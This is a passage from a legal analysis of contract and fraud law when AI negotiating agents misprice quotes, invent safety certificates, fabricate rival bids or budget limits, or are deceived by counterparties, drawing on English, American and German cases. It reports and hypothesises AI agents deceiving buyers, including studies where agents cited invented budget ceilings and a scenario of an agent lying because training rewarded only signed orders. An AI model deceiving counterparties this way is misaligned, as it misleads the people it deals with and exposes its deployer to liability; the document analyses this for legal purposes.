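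The drawback of a rule based on logs is that the result would depend on what the software happened to record. Logs can omit part of an agent's reasoning, as they did in the vending-machine emails that Li and colleagues studied. The rule would also reward deployers for keeping no logs. The legal scholar Oliver, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, warns that deciding what a program believed would be "difficult, unpredictable and expensive" for judges and juries. He was arguing against treating programs as legal agents, but the warning applies here too.

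**A reasonable trader's view.** Under Mance's approach, the court would ask what an honest buyer of industrial sensors would have thought of the quote. Such a buyer would have seen the mistake, because $4.90 is the list price with the decimal point in the wrong place. The seller does not need the log to prove this, though it would be useful evidence that the error was visible. Vincent Ooi's *Contracts Formed by Software* (2019) reaches a similar result through different reasoning. It criticises the theory that software is a "mere tool" because that theory binds users to every malfunction. As Cheong and Zou describe Ooi's proposal, the deployer bears the risk of software failure unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

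The three approaches give different results if the facts of Case 4 change slightly. In every row of the table, nobody at the buyer's company knew of the error or set out to exploit errors. In the last row, the seller's agent meant to quote $49 but wrote $39, and the buyer's agent guessed correctly that this was a slip.

| | Deployer's knowledge | Agent's log | Reasonable trader |
|---|---|---|---|
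| $4.90 quote, log notes a probable error (Case 4) | Sale stands | Seller can escape | Seller can escape |
| $4.90 quote, log says nothing | Sale stands | Sale stands | Seller can escape |
| $39 quote, log notes a probable error | Sale stands | Seller can escape | Sale stands |

The reasonable trader's view gives the most sensible results. A discount of about 20% on 10,000 units is believable, so a buyer should be able to rely on a $39 quote even if its software happened to flag it as a possible mistake. A seller should not lose $371,000 against its minimum merely because the buyer's agent kept a poor log. The approach would also treat human and automated buyers alike, as Low and Mik wanted. Its weakness is uncertainty over the wide range of prices between $39 and $4.90. Reasonable buyers might disagree about a $25 quote, and a company could not be sure its bargain would stand until a court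 had ruled.

Whatever test of knowledge a court applies, a company will still be bound by some of its agent's bad decisions. In *I, Contract*, Mark Giancaspro (2023) examined American, English and Australian law on autonomous contracts that make irrational decisions and concluded that the doctrine of mistake will usually not help. If the seller's agent misjudges the market and sells at $43 when it could have got $48, the seller has made a poor bargain, but the agent quoted a price it was allowed to offer.

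### A more generous rule in the United States

American law is easier on the seller. The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), another of the American Law Institute's summaries of case law. Section 153 lets a party cancel if it was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract and the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for it. The party must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it through its own fault.

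"Reason to know" is an objective standard, so the seller in Case 4 need not prove what the buyer's staff or its agent actually knew. The seller may not even need to prove that the error was obvious. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a California car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer had no reason to know of the error, but the California Supreme Court still let the dealer rescind the contract because enforcing it would have been unconscionable. That error cut the price by about 32%, compared with 90% in Case 4.

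The phrase "basic assumption" also covers more than the terms of the contract. The customers in *Quoine* might have argued that a working exchange was a basic assumption of their trades. In Case 3, the seller could argue that the buyer's supposed discount was a basic assumption, and that the buyer's side caused the mistake. Case 2 is harder because American courts do not usually treat beliefs about market conditions as basic assumptions.

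The buyer's best defence is in section 154, which says when a party bears the risk of its own mistake. One ground is that the party knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. The buyer would argue that everyone knows AI agents make errors, and that the seller accepted the risk by letting its agent send quotes without review. That argument would also put the risk on any company that knows its employees make typing errors, so a court should be reluctant to accept it. The argument is much stronger if the seller's agent misplaced a decimal point last month and the seller did nothing. The contract may also assign the risk to one party, or a court may do so because it is reasonable in the circumstances.

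Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has its own rule on errors, but it seldom helps a company. An *individual* who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Typically, someone types 1,000 instead of 10 and never sees a confirmation screen. The individual must give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. An employee who mistypes a company's order might qualify. In the sensor deal, no human typed anything, so neither company can use this right.

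Under another part of section 10, if the parties have agreed in advance on a security procedure to detect errors, a party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The sensor companies could agree that the seller's system will attach the list price to each quote and the buyer's system will flag any quote less than half of it. If the seller's system attached the list price and the buyer's agent accepted $4.90 without flagging it, the seller could avoid the effect of the error.

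Many retailers avoid the problem by delaying the contract. *Oops! The Legal Consequences of and Solutions to Online Pricing Errors* (Groebner, 2004) describes American online shops whose systems were designed to form no contract until the shop had verified the order. Amazon avoided a considerable loss by cancelling orders placed at a wrong price. As in Case 3, telling buyers that only the order system can accept an order would give the sensor seller the same protection.

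### Why silence is treated differently from a lie

A company may usually stay silent about the other side's misjudgement. In *Smith v Hughes*, Justice Blackburn said that "mere abstinence from disabusing the purchaser" of a false impression is not fraud. The English High Court applied the same idea in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008). Statoil's employee settled a claim over a ship's delay, believing that unloading had finished on 13 October when it had actually finished on 24 October. The other side noticed the error before agreeing and said nothing. The court held that the settlement was binding because the date was not one of its terms.

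The rule can look harsh, but a general duty to correct the other side's mistakes would be burdensome. Buyers and sellers profit from knowing more than each other, and much of that knowledge costs money to acquire. A buyer that has researched the sensor market should not have to tell the seller that it is charging too little. A lie is different because the speaker creates the false belief, and because a speaker who doesn't lie gives up only the advantage the lie would have brought.

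The ordinary freedom to stay silent does not cover Case 4, because the buyer's agent accepted a price that the seller evidently did not mean to offer. The buyer cannot fairly claim to have relied on the seller's promise to sell at that price. In the United States, section 161 of the Restatement goes further and can treat silence as a false statement, for example when a party knows that speaking up would correct the other's mistake about a basic assumption, and its silence falls short of good faith and fair dealing. Because the section requires knowledge, it again matters whether the agent's log counts as knowledge.

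An AI agent that is allowed to stay silent can easily make a false statement instead, because it tends to reply in full sentences. If the buyer's agent in Case 4 had simply accepted, it would have said nothing untrue. If it had also falsely said that $4.90 matched the seller's published price list, the seller could rely on misrepresentation as well as mistake.

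## Misrepresentation: undoing a deal when the listener was a program

Misrepresentation covers more kinds of error than the law of mistake does, but only if the other side made a false statement that helped cause the agreement. In Case 1, where the seller's agent invented a safety certificate, the buyer can probably cancel the contract without proving that anyone at the seller lied or even knew what the agent had written.

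### Why the buyer need not prove intent

*Lester A. Barrer v. Women's National Bank* (D.C. Circuit, 1985) contains one of the clearer American explanations of the rule. A man who had lost his home in a tax sale borrowed $17,400 from the bank to buy it back. The bank stopped the cheque after learning that he was six months behind on his mortgage (he recalled saying he thought it was two), so he lost the house. A magistrate ruled for the bank without a trial. The appeal judges agreed that an innocent misstatement can undo a contract, but sent the case back because the magistrate had considered only whether the borrower's statements were false and important.

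Drawing on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the judges required the party that wants to cancel to prove four things:

- The other side made an assertion "not in accord with the facts".
- The assertion was material, meaning that it was likely to lead a reasonable person to agree.
- The party relied on it, though it need not have been the only or main reason for agreeing.
- The reliance was justified.

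The District of Columbia adds a fifth requirement, that the party received something less valuable than it reasonably expected, or significantly different.

None of these elements concerns the speaker's intentions. Under section 164 of the Restatement, a contract is voidable if the misrepresentation was either fraudulent or material, as a law lecture transcribed on Amara explains. A claimant who proves that the statement was material therefore doesn't need to prove fraud. CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, a teaching text, gives the example of a bookseller who sells a copy of *Oliver Twist* for $4,000 as a first edition without checking. The book is a third edition worth about $2,000. The buyer can cancel the sale even though she cannot prove the intent required for fraud.

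The D.C. Circuit's reason for the rule is that, between two innocent parties, the one that made the false statement should bear the loss. This reasoning applies well to AI agents, since the seller chose to let its agent describe the goods and the buyer had no say. The rule already covers human agents. LexPlug's *Foster v. Cross* describes a 1982 Alaska case in which a broker told a landowner that the buyers he represented were financially strong. The court held that a material misstatement by the other party's agent makes a contract voidable even if the agent made it innocently.

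English law also allows rescission for innocent misrepresentation. Roach (2016), in *Card and James' Business Law*, lists innocent misrepresentation as one of four types and notes that the false statement may be of law or fact. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, writes that the traditional principles depend on human intention and agency, which describes fraud fairly but rescission much less well. Whether a sensor holds a certificate is a question of present fact, and it would matter to a buyer that cannot lawfully sell equipment with uncertified parts. Misrepresentation is therefore the buyer's easiest claim in Case 1.

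A company can also misrepresent something without saying anything false. Under section 160 of the Restatement, deliberately hiding a fact counts as denying it, for example if the seller deletes the words "certificate expired" from a data sheet. Under section 161, a party may have to correct an earlier statement that it knows is no longer true. If the sensors lose their certificate on Wednesday, a seller that knows this cannot let its agent close the deal on Friday without correcting what the agent wrote on Monday. Both rules depend on intention or knowledge, so they are harder to apply to an agent acting alone.

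Section 163 deals with falsehoods about the contract itself, such as presenting a purchase order as a request for a quote. The deceived party may have made no contract. But the rule, which LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation* quotes, protects only a party that had no reasonable opportunity to learn the essential terms. An agent that received the whole document could have read it in seconds, so the rule would rarely protect its deployer.

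### Who believed in the certificate?

English law also gives the buyer in Case 1 a claim for damages, which does depend on belief. Under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a company whose misrepresentation causes loss is liable as if it had committed fraud, unless it proves that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" its statement until the contract was concluded. Holder and McDonald doubt whether a company can have "made" a representation it was unaware of. Even if the law attributes the agent's message to the seller, a court must still decide whose belief to examine.

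If nobody at the seller ever thought about a certificate, nobody believed that one existed, so on a literal reading the defence fails. The seller might argue that its agent held the belief, but the defence would still fail in Case 1 because an agent that invents a certificate has no reasonable ground for believing that it exists.

The question is harder when the agent took the false statement from a source. Suppose an employee correctly recorded a certificate in the seller's product database in March, the certifier withdrew it in June, and the seller's agent repeated the entry in July. The employee had good reason to believe the entry, and a court could fairly treat that belief as the seller's. But if the certifier's email about the withdrawal reached the seller's inbox nine hours before the agents made the contract, the seller would struggle to show that its belief was still reasonable by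 then, even if nobody had opened the email.

*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) suggests that a court would be strict about what counts as reasonable grounds for a belief. A barge company's manager overstated how much its barges could carry because he relied on his memory of an incorrect entry in Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work on ships. The company's own shipping documents had the right figure. A majority of the English Court of Appeal held that the company had not proved reasonable grounds for his belief. A seller whose agent ignores the correct entry in the product database would have an even weaker defence.

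The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, has proposed judging carelessness over a chatbot's false statement mainly by the human decisions that allowed it, such as those about design, testing and deployment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms. This approach works for ordinary negligence but fits section 2(1) badly, because a seller that tested its agent thoroughly may have good reason to trust it in general yet have no belief about whether these particular sensors hold a certificate.

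The taskforce also thinks that someone who only passes on information labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is right, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A seller could try to rely on this by labelling each message "AI-generated". The label should not help much if the seller has put the agent forward to negotiate on its behalf, because the taskforce treats that as a reason for liability.

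### Facts, opinions and bluffs

Case 2 is harder because an agent's remarks about its company's bargaining position may not count as statements of fact, or may be statements that nobody should rely on.

Honest opinions usually fall outside the rule. In *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1927), a New Zealand landowner told buyers that his land could support two thousand sheep. legalguide.ie's *Bisset v Wilkinson & Anor* reproduces his evidence that this "was my idea and still is my idea". The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, held that the buyers could not rescind because his statement was only an honest estimate. Predictions and sales talk get similar treatment, as in the lecture on Amara's example of a salesman who bets that a customer will get a lot of dates in a new suit.

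An opinion can imply facts, especially when the speaker knows much more than the listener. Under section 168 of the Restatement, a listener may sometimes assume that the speaker knows enough to justify the opinion. If the seller's agent writes that the company considers its sensors safe for use in chemical plants, a buyer could reasonably assume that someone has tested them.

Suppose the buyer's agent writes that the buyer will pay no more than $44, when the buyer's real limit is $50. This is a false statement of fact, because the Restatement treats a person's state of mind as a fact, as did an English judge in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). But negotiators expect each other to understate their limits, so the statement may not be material and the seller may not be justified in relying on it. A comment to the American Bar Association's model ethics rules for lawyers likewise treats statements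 about price, value and acceptable settlements as ordinarily not statements of material fact.

The English case of *Vernon v Keys* (1810) involved almost this situation. The buyer of a business falsely told the seller that the buyer's partners would not pay more than £4,500, and the court refused to let the seller sue for deceit. The decision counts against any seller complaining about an invented budget, although a modern judge might be less tolerant of a more elaborate lie.

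Inventing a rival bid is riskier for the agent's company than inventing a budget. Whether another company has made an offer is a fact about the outside world, and the other side usually can't check it. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord obtained a higher rent by falsely telling a tenant that someone else had offered to pay it. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue, because the lie went beyond ordinary sales talk. An invented bid and an invented budget might each move the sensor price by $30,000, but only the bid is likely to make the contract voidable.

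The exact wording therefore matters, as these possible messages in Case 2 show:

| What the agent writes | What it asserts | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "These sensors are worth $44 at most." | An opinion about value | Usually no claim |
| "We won't pay more than $44." | A present intention | Fact in theory, but usually no claim |
| "Our finance committee capped this order at $440,000 on Tuesday." | A past event | Uncertain; stronger for the seller in the United States than under *Vernon v Keys* |
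| "Another maker offered us $43 yesterday." | A third party's offer | Probably a misrepresentation |

A human buyer might say only "we won't pay more than $44", but an AI agent often adds a reason. The agents that Gervais and Nay tested, for example, cited budget ceilings that nobody had given them. An invented reason can take the statement beyond the bluffing that the law tolerates.

A claim about a rival bid that would succeed elsewhere could still fail in the District of Columbia, which has an extra requirement. The buyer in Case 2 may not meet it, because the buyer receives exactly the sensors it expected, only at a higher price.

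### Can a program be deceived?

Deceiving a person means making them believe something false, so if no one at the buying company read the message about the certificate, the seller might argue that it deceived nobody. The English High Court rejected a similar argument in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), which closely resembles Case 3.

FleetPro ran a discount scheme for members of a pilots' association and their families. Pinsent Masons' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that FleetPro placed 217 orders for Renault cars in ten months, only three of which came from people entitled to the discount. FleetPro's director, Russell Thoms, emailed the orders with the scheme's code to a Renault sales executive, who printed them for an assistant to type into the computer. The rest of the process was automatic, according to SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007).

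Judge Richard Seymour described the assistant's brain as "the last human brain in contact with the claim" that an order qualified. He saw "no objection in principle" to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the machine is set up to handle the false information differently from true information. On that test, the false statement only has to change what the program does, so the program need not have beliefs.

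The ruling carries limited weight. Renault lost because it made a profit on every car and could not prove a loss, and SCL notes that the decision is not strictly a precedent. Two people at Renault also handled the orders before the computer did, and the liar was a person. The judgment is good support for treating a program as a listener, but it offers little help when the speaker is also a program.

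Parliament had dealt with the same problem in criminal law a year earlier. Under section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a statement sent to a machine that handles messages can count as a representation, even if no person receives it. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had thought the provision unnecessary, although it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. The section does not govern rescission, but a civil judge would need a good reason to hold that a message to an AI agent is not a representation when the criminal law can treat it as one.

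German legislators instead created a separate offence in 1986, section 263a of the German Criminal Code. Ordinary fraud under section 263 requires the offender to deceive a natural person. The new offence covers obtaining an unlawful benefit by influencing the result of data processing, including through "use of incorrect or incomplete data" (as translated in Lewik's *Computer fraud section 263a German Criminal Code*).

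Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2013), explained that section 263a fills a gap, because a person who manipulates a computer usually deceives no human being. The court reads the offence narrowly and asks whether the same conduct would have been fraud if a human had been in the machine's place. The defendant, a finance broker, had entered false customer details to open accounts at Postbank. He was not guilty of computer fraud because the bank had authorised him to open accounts himself, so he would not have deceived anyone else even if a clerk had done the processing. The court held him guilty of breach of trust instead.

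Later that year, the court held that entering an invented debt in an automated court payment procedure does count as using incorrect data, according to the case note *Computerbetrug im automatisierten Mahnverfahren*. A false certificate claim in a purchasing system could presumably qualify too, if a person entered it with the necessary intent.

In *IT-Strafrecht*, Altenhain criticises German scholars who imagine a human in the machine's place and then include everything that human would have inferred without being told. Altenhain objects that computers do not understand subtext. That was a good objection for cash machines, but it is weaker for language models. If a seller's agent writes that its sensors are "already running in every regulated plant in the country", a buyer's agent may well treat them as certified, although the message never mentions a certificate.

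### Rerunning the agent to test reliance

Judge Seymour's test is easy to apply to a program that gives a discount whenever it receives the right code, and fairly easy to apply to a buyer's AI agent told to buy only certified sensors. If the instructions did not mention certificates, the buyer needs other evidence that the false claim affected its agent's decision.

When the listener is a person, judges often infer reliance from the circumstances. New Law Journal's *Misrepresentation* (2007) summarises *Ross River v Cambridge City Football Club*, in which an experienced negotiator had lied to influence a deal. The High Court drew "the most powerful inference" that the lie had worked. That inference is harder to draw when nobody told the seller's agent to lie. But the buyer can test for reliance by running its own agent through the same negotiation again, which is impossible with a person.

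In an invented example, an expert reruns the buyer's agent 200 times with the certificate claim in the seller's message, and it accepts the $49 price 184 times (92%). The expert then removes the claim and runs the agent another 200 times, and it accepts 22 times (11%). Random variation could move the 81-point gap by about six points either way, so chance does not explain it.

The figures can also be used to estimate roughly how likely it is that the claim led the agent to accept, which is what a court would ask. Without the claim, the agent accepts about 22 times in 200. If the claim never put the agent off a deal it would otherwise have made, it accounts for the other 162 of the 184 acceptances, or 88%, well above the usual civil standard of more likely than not. The buyer may not need so large a share, since under the Restatement a misrepresentation does not have to be the main reason for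 agreeing.

However, the result is only as reliable as the copy of the agent. Developers update and withdraw models, sometimes within months, and a test on a newer version measures the behavior of an agent that took no part in the deal. Missing context can matter just as much. Suppose the original agent had a stored note that this supplier's products were always certified, but the expert did not have it. With the note restored, the agent might accept 150 times out of 200 even without the claim. The claim would then account for only 34 of the 184 acceptances, or 18%, and the buyer's case would look much weaker.

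Randomness leaves some doubt even with a perfect copy of the agent. The reruns show how often the agent would have accepted without the claim, but not whether it would have done so in the actual deal. More runs would narrow the margin of error without removing that doubt. Courts accept similar uncertainty about people, so this should not rule the test out.

Experts also have to decide what should replace the false claim. Judge Seymour compared the false information with the correct information, which here would mean telling the agent that the sensors have no certificate. Deleting the claim is a different test and might give a different result. For example, the agent could ask for a certificate, and the expert would then have to invent the seller's reply. Both companies should agree on the comparison before anyone runs it, or each will choose the version that helps its own case.

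In Case 2, the expert should record prices rather than count acceptances. Counting acceptances would miss most of the effect, because a buyer's agent that needs sensors may accept whether or not it is told about a rival bid, but at a different price. If the prices average $48 with the invented bid and $45 without it, that is good evidence that the lie affected the deal.

### When the agent could have checked

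Suppose the certifier keeps a free public register, and the buyer's agent had web access but never checked the register. The seller will argue that the buyer had no right to rely on a claim its agent could have disproved in a second.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Cousineau v. Walker* (1980) is strong authority against the seller. A contractor in the gravel business agreed to pay $385,000 for land that the seller had advertised as having 580 feet of highway frontage and a large gravel deposit. The land had 415 feet of frontage, and the gravel ran out after 6,000 cubic yards. The contractor had not examined the public land records, ordered a survey or obtained the engineer's report that the listing mentioned. The court still let him rescind. It held that a buyer can rescind even for an innocent misrepresentation, unless the buyer's failure to discover the truth was "wholly irrational, preposterous,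 or in bad faith".

The judges compared land sales with sales of goods, in which a seller's factual statement can become an express warranty, a promise that forms part of the contract. That protection also covers sophisticated commercial buyers. The sensors in Case 1 are goods, so the buyer might have a warranty claim as well as a right to rescind. Under English law, too, a buyer can rescind despite failing to check what the seller said. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), the Court of Appeal released a solicitor from a contract to buy a house that came with a share in a law practice, although he could have discovered the practice's true income by reading papers the seller had offered him.

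Those buyers would have needed hours or days to investigate, but an AI agent can search a register almost instantly. Its failure to check therefore looks worse, but should not by itself defeat the claim, because carelessness is not the test. The failure is more damaging as evidence that the buyer did not care whether the statement was true. In *Barrer*, the bank could have obtained a credit report in minutes but did not request one. The D.C. Circuit thought this might suggest that sympathy for the borrower, rather than his statements, had led to the loan. A sensor buyer whose agent regularly bought uncertified parts would face the same suspicion.

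The buyer's case for undoing the deal is much weaker if its agent searched the register, found no certificate and accepted anyway. A person who knows the truth does not rely on the lie, and a court could reasonably treat a search result stored in the buyer's system as the buyer's knowledge. A log entry such as "register unavailable, certificate unverified" would be less damaging because it shows uncertainty rather than knowledge.

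In Case 3, the seller's agent could have found the truth in its own company's customer records, but *FleetPro* still helps the seller. Judge Seymour found that two Renault employees had either understood what FleetPro was doing or closed their eyes to it, yet he held that Renault had relied on the false orders. He followed a 1914 ruling that a fraudster cannot escape liability by showing that the victim's agent knew the truth. Since that ruling concerned fraud, the seller may not be able to use it if the buyer's invented discount was an innocent misrepresentation.

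### Clauses that deny any reliance

A seller worried about its agent's statements may add a clause in which the buyer agrees that it has not relied on any of those statements. If the buyer's agent accepts the terms and the buyer later tries to cancel, the seller will cite that clause.

Under section 3 of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a term in an English business contract that excludes liability or a remedy for misrepresentation has no effect unless it is reasonable, and the party using it must prove that it is. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied this test to a lease in which the tenant had agreed it was not relying on the landlord's statements. The court held the clause unreasonable because it would have made the landlord's answers to the tenant's formal questions worthless. A clause disclaiming everything a negotiating agent writes is open to the same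 criticism. The seller would have a better argument if the clause covered only the agent's messages and directed the buyer to a data sheet that the seller's staff had checked.

American courts vary more. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), a buyer claimed that the seller had lied about a building's expenses. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the buyer had specifically agreed that it was not relying on statements about expenses, though a general clause would not have been enough. So in New York, a clause saying that the sensor buyer is not relying on statements about safety certificates could defeat its claim, even if reruns showed that the seller's statement about them had changed its agent's decision.

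### Using the right to cancel

A company that delays can lose the right to cancel, so the buyer in Case 1 should tell the seller promptly and stop its systems from accepting further deliveries. In England, section 1 of the 1967 Act preserves the right to rescind even if both sides have performed the contract or the false statement has become one of its terms.

Undoing the deal is simple if all 10,000 sensors are still in their boxes, because the buyer returns them and recovers its $490,000. If it has already installed 3,000 of them, the refund is harder to calculate. In *Cousineau*, the buyers had paid $99,000, but the Alaska Supreme Court required their refund to be reduced to account for the gravel they had removed, the damage to a building and a fair rent for the land.

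If the misrepresentation was not fraudulent, section 2(2) of the 1967 Act also lets an English court keep the contract in force and award damages instead of rescission. The court considers how serious the misrepresentation was, what the deceived party would lose if the contract stood, and what the other side would lose if it were rescinded. A false certificate that makes the sensors unusable is a strong reason to let the buyer cancel. An invented rival bid that added $3 to the price of working sensors is a much weaker one, especially if the seller made them to order.

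A deceived company may not want rescission. If the rival bid in Case 2 raised the price from $45 to $48 per sensor, the buyer cannot use rescission to recover the extra $30,000 and still keep the sensors. To rescind, it must return the whole order, so a factory that needs the sensors on Monday may prefer to keep them and sue for damages.

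## Fraud: whose intent counts when no person told the lie

A deceived buyer that keeps the sensors can sue for damages, and it will usually recover the most if it can prove deceit. Deceit requires scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. In Case 1, the seller's agent wrote that the sensors held a safety certificate, and perhaps no employee of the seller saw the message before the buyer's agent accepted. The buyer must still show that the seller had scienter, and lawyers disagree about where to look for it.

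### What deceit requires

The English test for fraud comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus stated that it had the right to run its trams by steam. It needed a government department's consent, which the directors took for granted and then failed to get for most of the line. Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued the directors and lost. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that they had honestly believed the statement. Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Someone who believes a false statement for bad reasons is merely careless, although very bad reasons may lead a court to doubt that the belief was genuine.

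The claimant must also prove that the defendant intended the claimant to act on the statement, and that the claimant did so and lost money. Reliance by a program probably counts, as *FleetPro* suggests, but it can be difficult to prove. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* describes how Denmark's tax authority lost a £1.4 billion fraud claim after an English court ruled that the alleged fraud had not misled the authority's automated system into paying refunds.

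American law is similar. Under sections 525 and 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes it is false, is less confident in it than they say or imply, or knows they lack the basis for it that they claim or imply. The listener must also have justifiably relied on the statement. Many states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

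The wording about a missing basis could help a buyer in Case 1. Saying that sensors hold a certificate implies that someone has looked it up. If a sales manager knows the agent cannot see the certificate records but lets it answer questions about certificates, the manager knows its answers will have no basis.

### Why a buyer would still allege fraud

Suppose the contract caps the seller's liability at the $490,000 price, and the buyer spends $1.6 million recalling machines that contain the uncertified sensors. The cap may limit a claim for carelessness or breach of contract, but English courts do not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud, and American courts are generally hostile to such terms too.

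Fraud also affects the damages a court awards. In England, a fraudulent seller must pay for all the loss that flows directly from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen it, and cannot reduce the damages by showing that the buyer was careless. The rule on carelessness would matter if the buyer's agent could have found the truth in a public register. In the United States, a court may add punitive damages.

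An English buyer gains less from alleging fraud against the company it contracted with. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act already gives it damages as if for fraud, unless the seller can show it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. English barristers may not allege fraud without reasonably credible evidence, which is hard to find while the seller holds the agent's logs. The buyer may do better to claim under section 2(1) first and add fraud if the logs support it.

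### Four versions of the false certificate

The answer can depend on what the seller's staff did, so the versions of Case 1 below vary their conduct. In each version, the seller's product database correctly shows that the sensors have no certificate, and the agent has read that entry.

- **The instructed lie.** The sales manager knows there is no certificate but tells the agent to assure buyers that there is one.
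- **The ignored lies.** Nobody tells the agent to lie. A month before the sale, the manager reads two logs in which it invented certificates for other buyers, realises they are false and leaves it running unchanged.
- **The rewarded lie.** The manager trains the agent with a score that counts signed orders and nothing else. Nobody considers whether it might lie, and nobody reads its logs.
- **The unexpected lie.** The seller tells the agent to repeat only what the database contains, tests it on 500 questions about certificates without finding one invention, and checks a sample of its logs every week. The agent invents a certificate anyway.

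### Looking only at what people knew

The most traditional approach is to ask what the seller's staff knew and intended. On that approach, a lie that a manager told the agent to tell is plainly fraud, because the agent only delivered the manager's own false statement. Using a messenger who doesn't know the statement is false does not protect the seller either. In *Ludgater v Love* (1881), a farmer who knew his sheep were diseased sent his son, who did not know, to sell them. The son told the buyer they were sound, and the father was liable for deceit.

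The ignored lies are probably fraud too. The manager never saw the message to this buyer, but somebody who knows that an agent invents certificates would struggle to claim an honest belief in the next one. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, suggests a similar rule for AI companies whose programs produce dangerous misinformation, such as an invented quotation from a medical source. Under that rule, a company might be liable for a knowing falsehood if it has actual notice of the false output and refuses to block it. The manager would have a better defence if the earlier lies had been about delivery dates, because they would have shown that the agent was unreliable but not that it invented certificates.

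A lie that the agent told because lying was rewarded is much harder to classify. A manager who never thinks about honesty is careless, and under *Derry v Peek* carelessness is not fraud. Published experiments would not prove that the manager knew the agent might lie, but an email saying "I don't mind what it tells them as long as they sign" probably would.

The buyer might instead read Lord Herschell's definition literally, since it covers statements made without belief in their truth. Nobody at the seller believed the statement about the certificate, because nobody had thought about it. But that reading would make every statement an AI agent invents fraudulent, however careful the deployer had been. Lord Herschell was describing a person who speaks without believing what they say, which is dishonest. A court is unlikely to find dishonesty merely because no person was involved.

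Under this approach, a lie that the company did not expect its AI agent to tell is not fraud. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that would not help the buyer, who would still have to prove scienter.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on deceit

England's most authoritative guidance, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, also concentrates on people. The taskforce, chaired by the leading judge Geoffrey Vos, published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement is not binding, as Pinsent Masons notes, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted earlier ones. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), for example, a High Court judge relied on the taskforce's analysis in deciding that bitcoin is property.

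The statement focuses on non-deliberate harm. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* lists deceit, negligent misrepresentation and defamation among the subjects the statement covers. Deceit fits slightly awkwardly there, since most people who commit it mean to mislead.

The taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statements could amount to deceit on two conditions, according to quotations in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The developer or user must have "intended that the AI should produce the false output", or been reckless about its truth. They must also have intended someone to believe it. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person who was not reckless meets the test only if they had "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters".

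That phrase suggests that the defendant may not need to know a message's exact words. In the version with the ignored lies, the manager knew what kind of claim the agent was making and left the agent in a job where buyers would act on its answers. A court could infer that the manager meant buyers to believe those answers. The rewarded lie would probably fail the test, unless a court took a very broad view of recklessness.

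The buyer must also show that the seller made the statement. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English case decides whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. The taskforce thinks a company may be responsible if it adopts what a chatbot wrote or, as in Case 1, puts the program forward to speak for it. The buyer should therefore be able to show that the seller made the statement, and can concentrate on proving intent.

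### Treating the agent's "knowledge" as the company's

If a human salesperson had knowingly lied about the certificate, the buyer would not need to prove that anyone else at the seller knew. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for a tort (a civil wrong), including fraud, that its agent commits while acting with apparent authority in dealings with a third party. English law is much the same. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him, and the firm was liable although it was innocent and gained nothing.

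Gervais and Nay cite section 7.08 when they discuss the false budget limits in their negotiation experiment, and they think a principal should answer for such lies. In all four versions of Case 1, the agent had read a database entry showing no certificate. If a court treated that entry as the agent's knowledge and attributed that knowledge to the seller, the seller would be liable for fraud in every version, including the one with the unexpected lie.

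Section 7.08 makes a principal liable for its agent's tort, but a program cannot commit a tort. The taskforce draws the same conclusion for English law. Enyo Law explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts, although an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful use of one. To hold the principal liable anyway, a court would have to extend the rule by analogy.

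There is a fair argument for holding a company liable for fraud when its AI agent deceives a buyer, even if no person told the lie. A buyer deceived by a salesperson can recover from an innocent employer, and replacing the salesperson with software should not leave the buyer worse off. The employer is liable because it put the salesperson in a position to deceive customers, and a company that deploys an AI agent has done the same.

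However, reading a database entry does not prove that the agent "knew" a statement was false when it made it. The entry may have dropped out of the text the model was working from, or the model may have confused two products. The reasoning summaries that Li and colleagues studied rarely confirmed an intent to mislead, and a claimant would face the same uncertainty.

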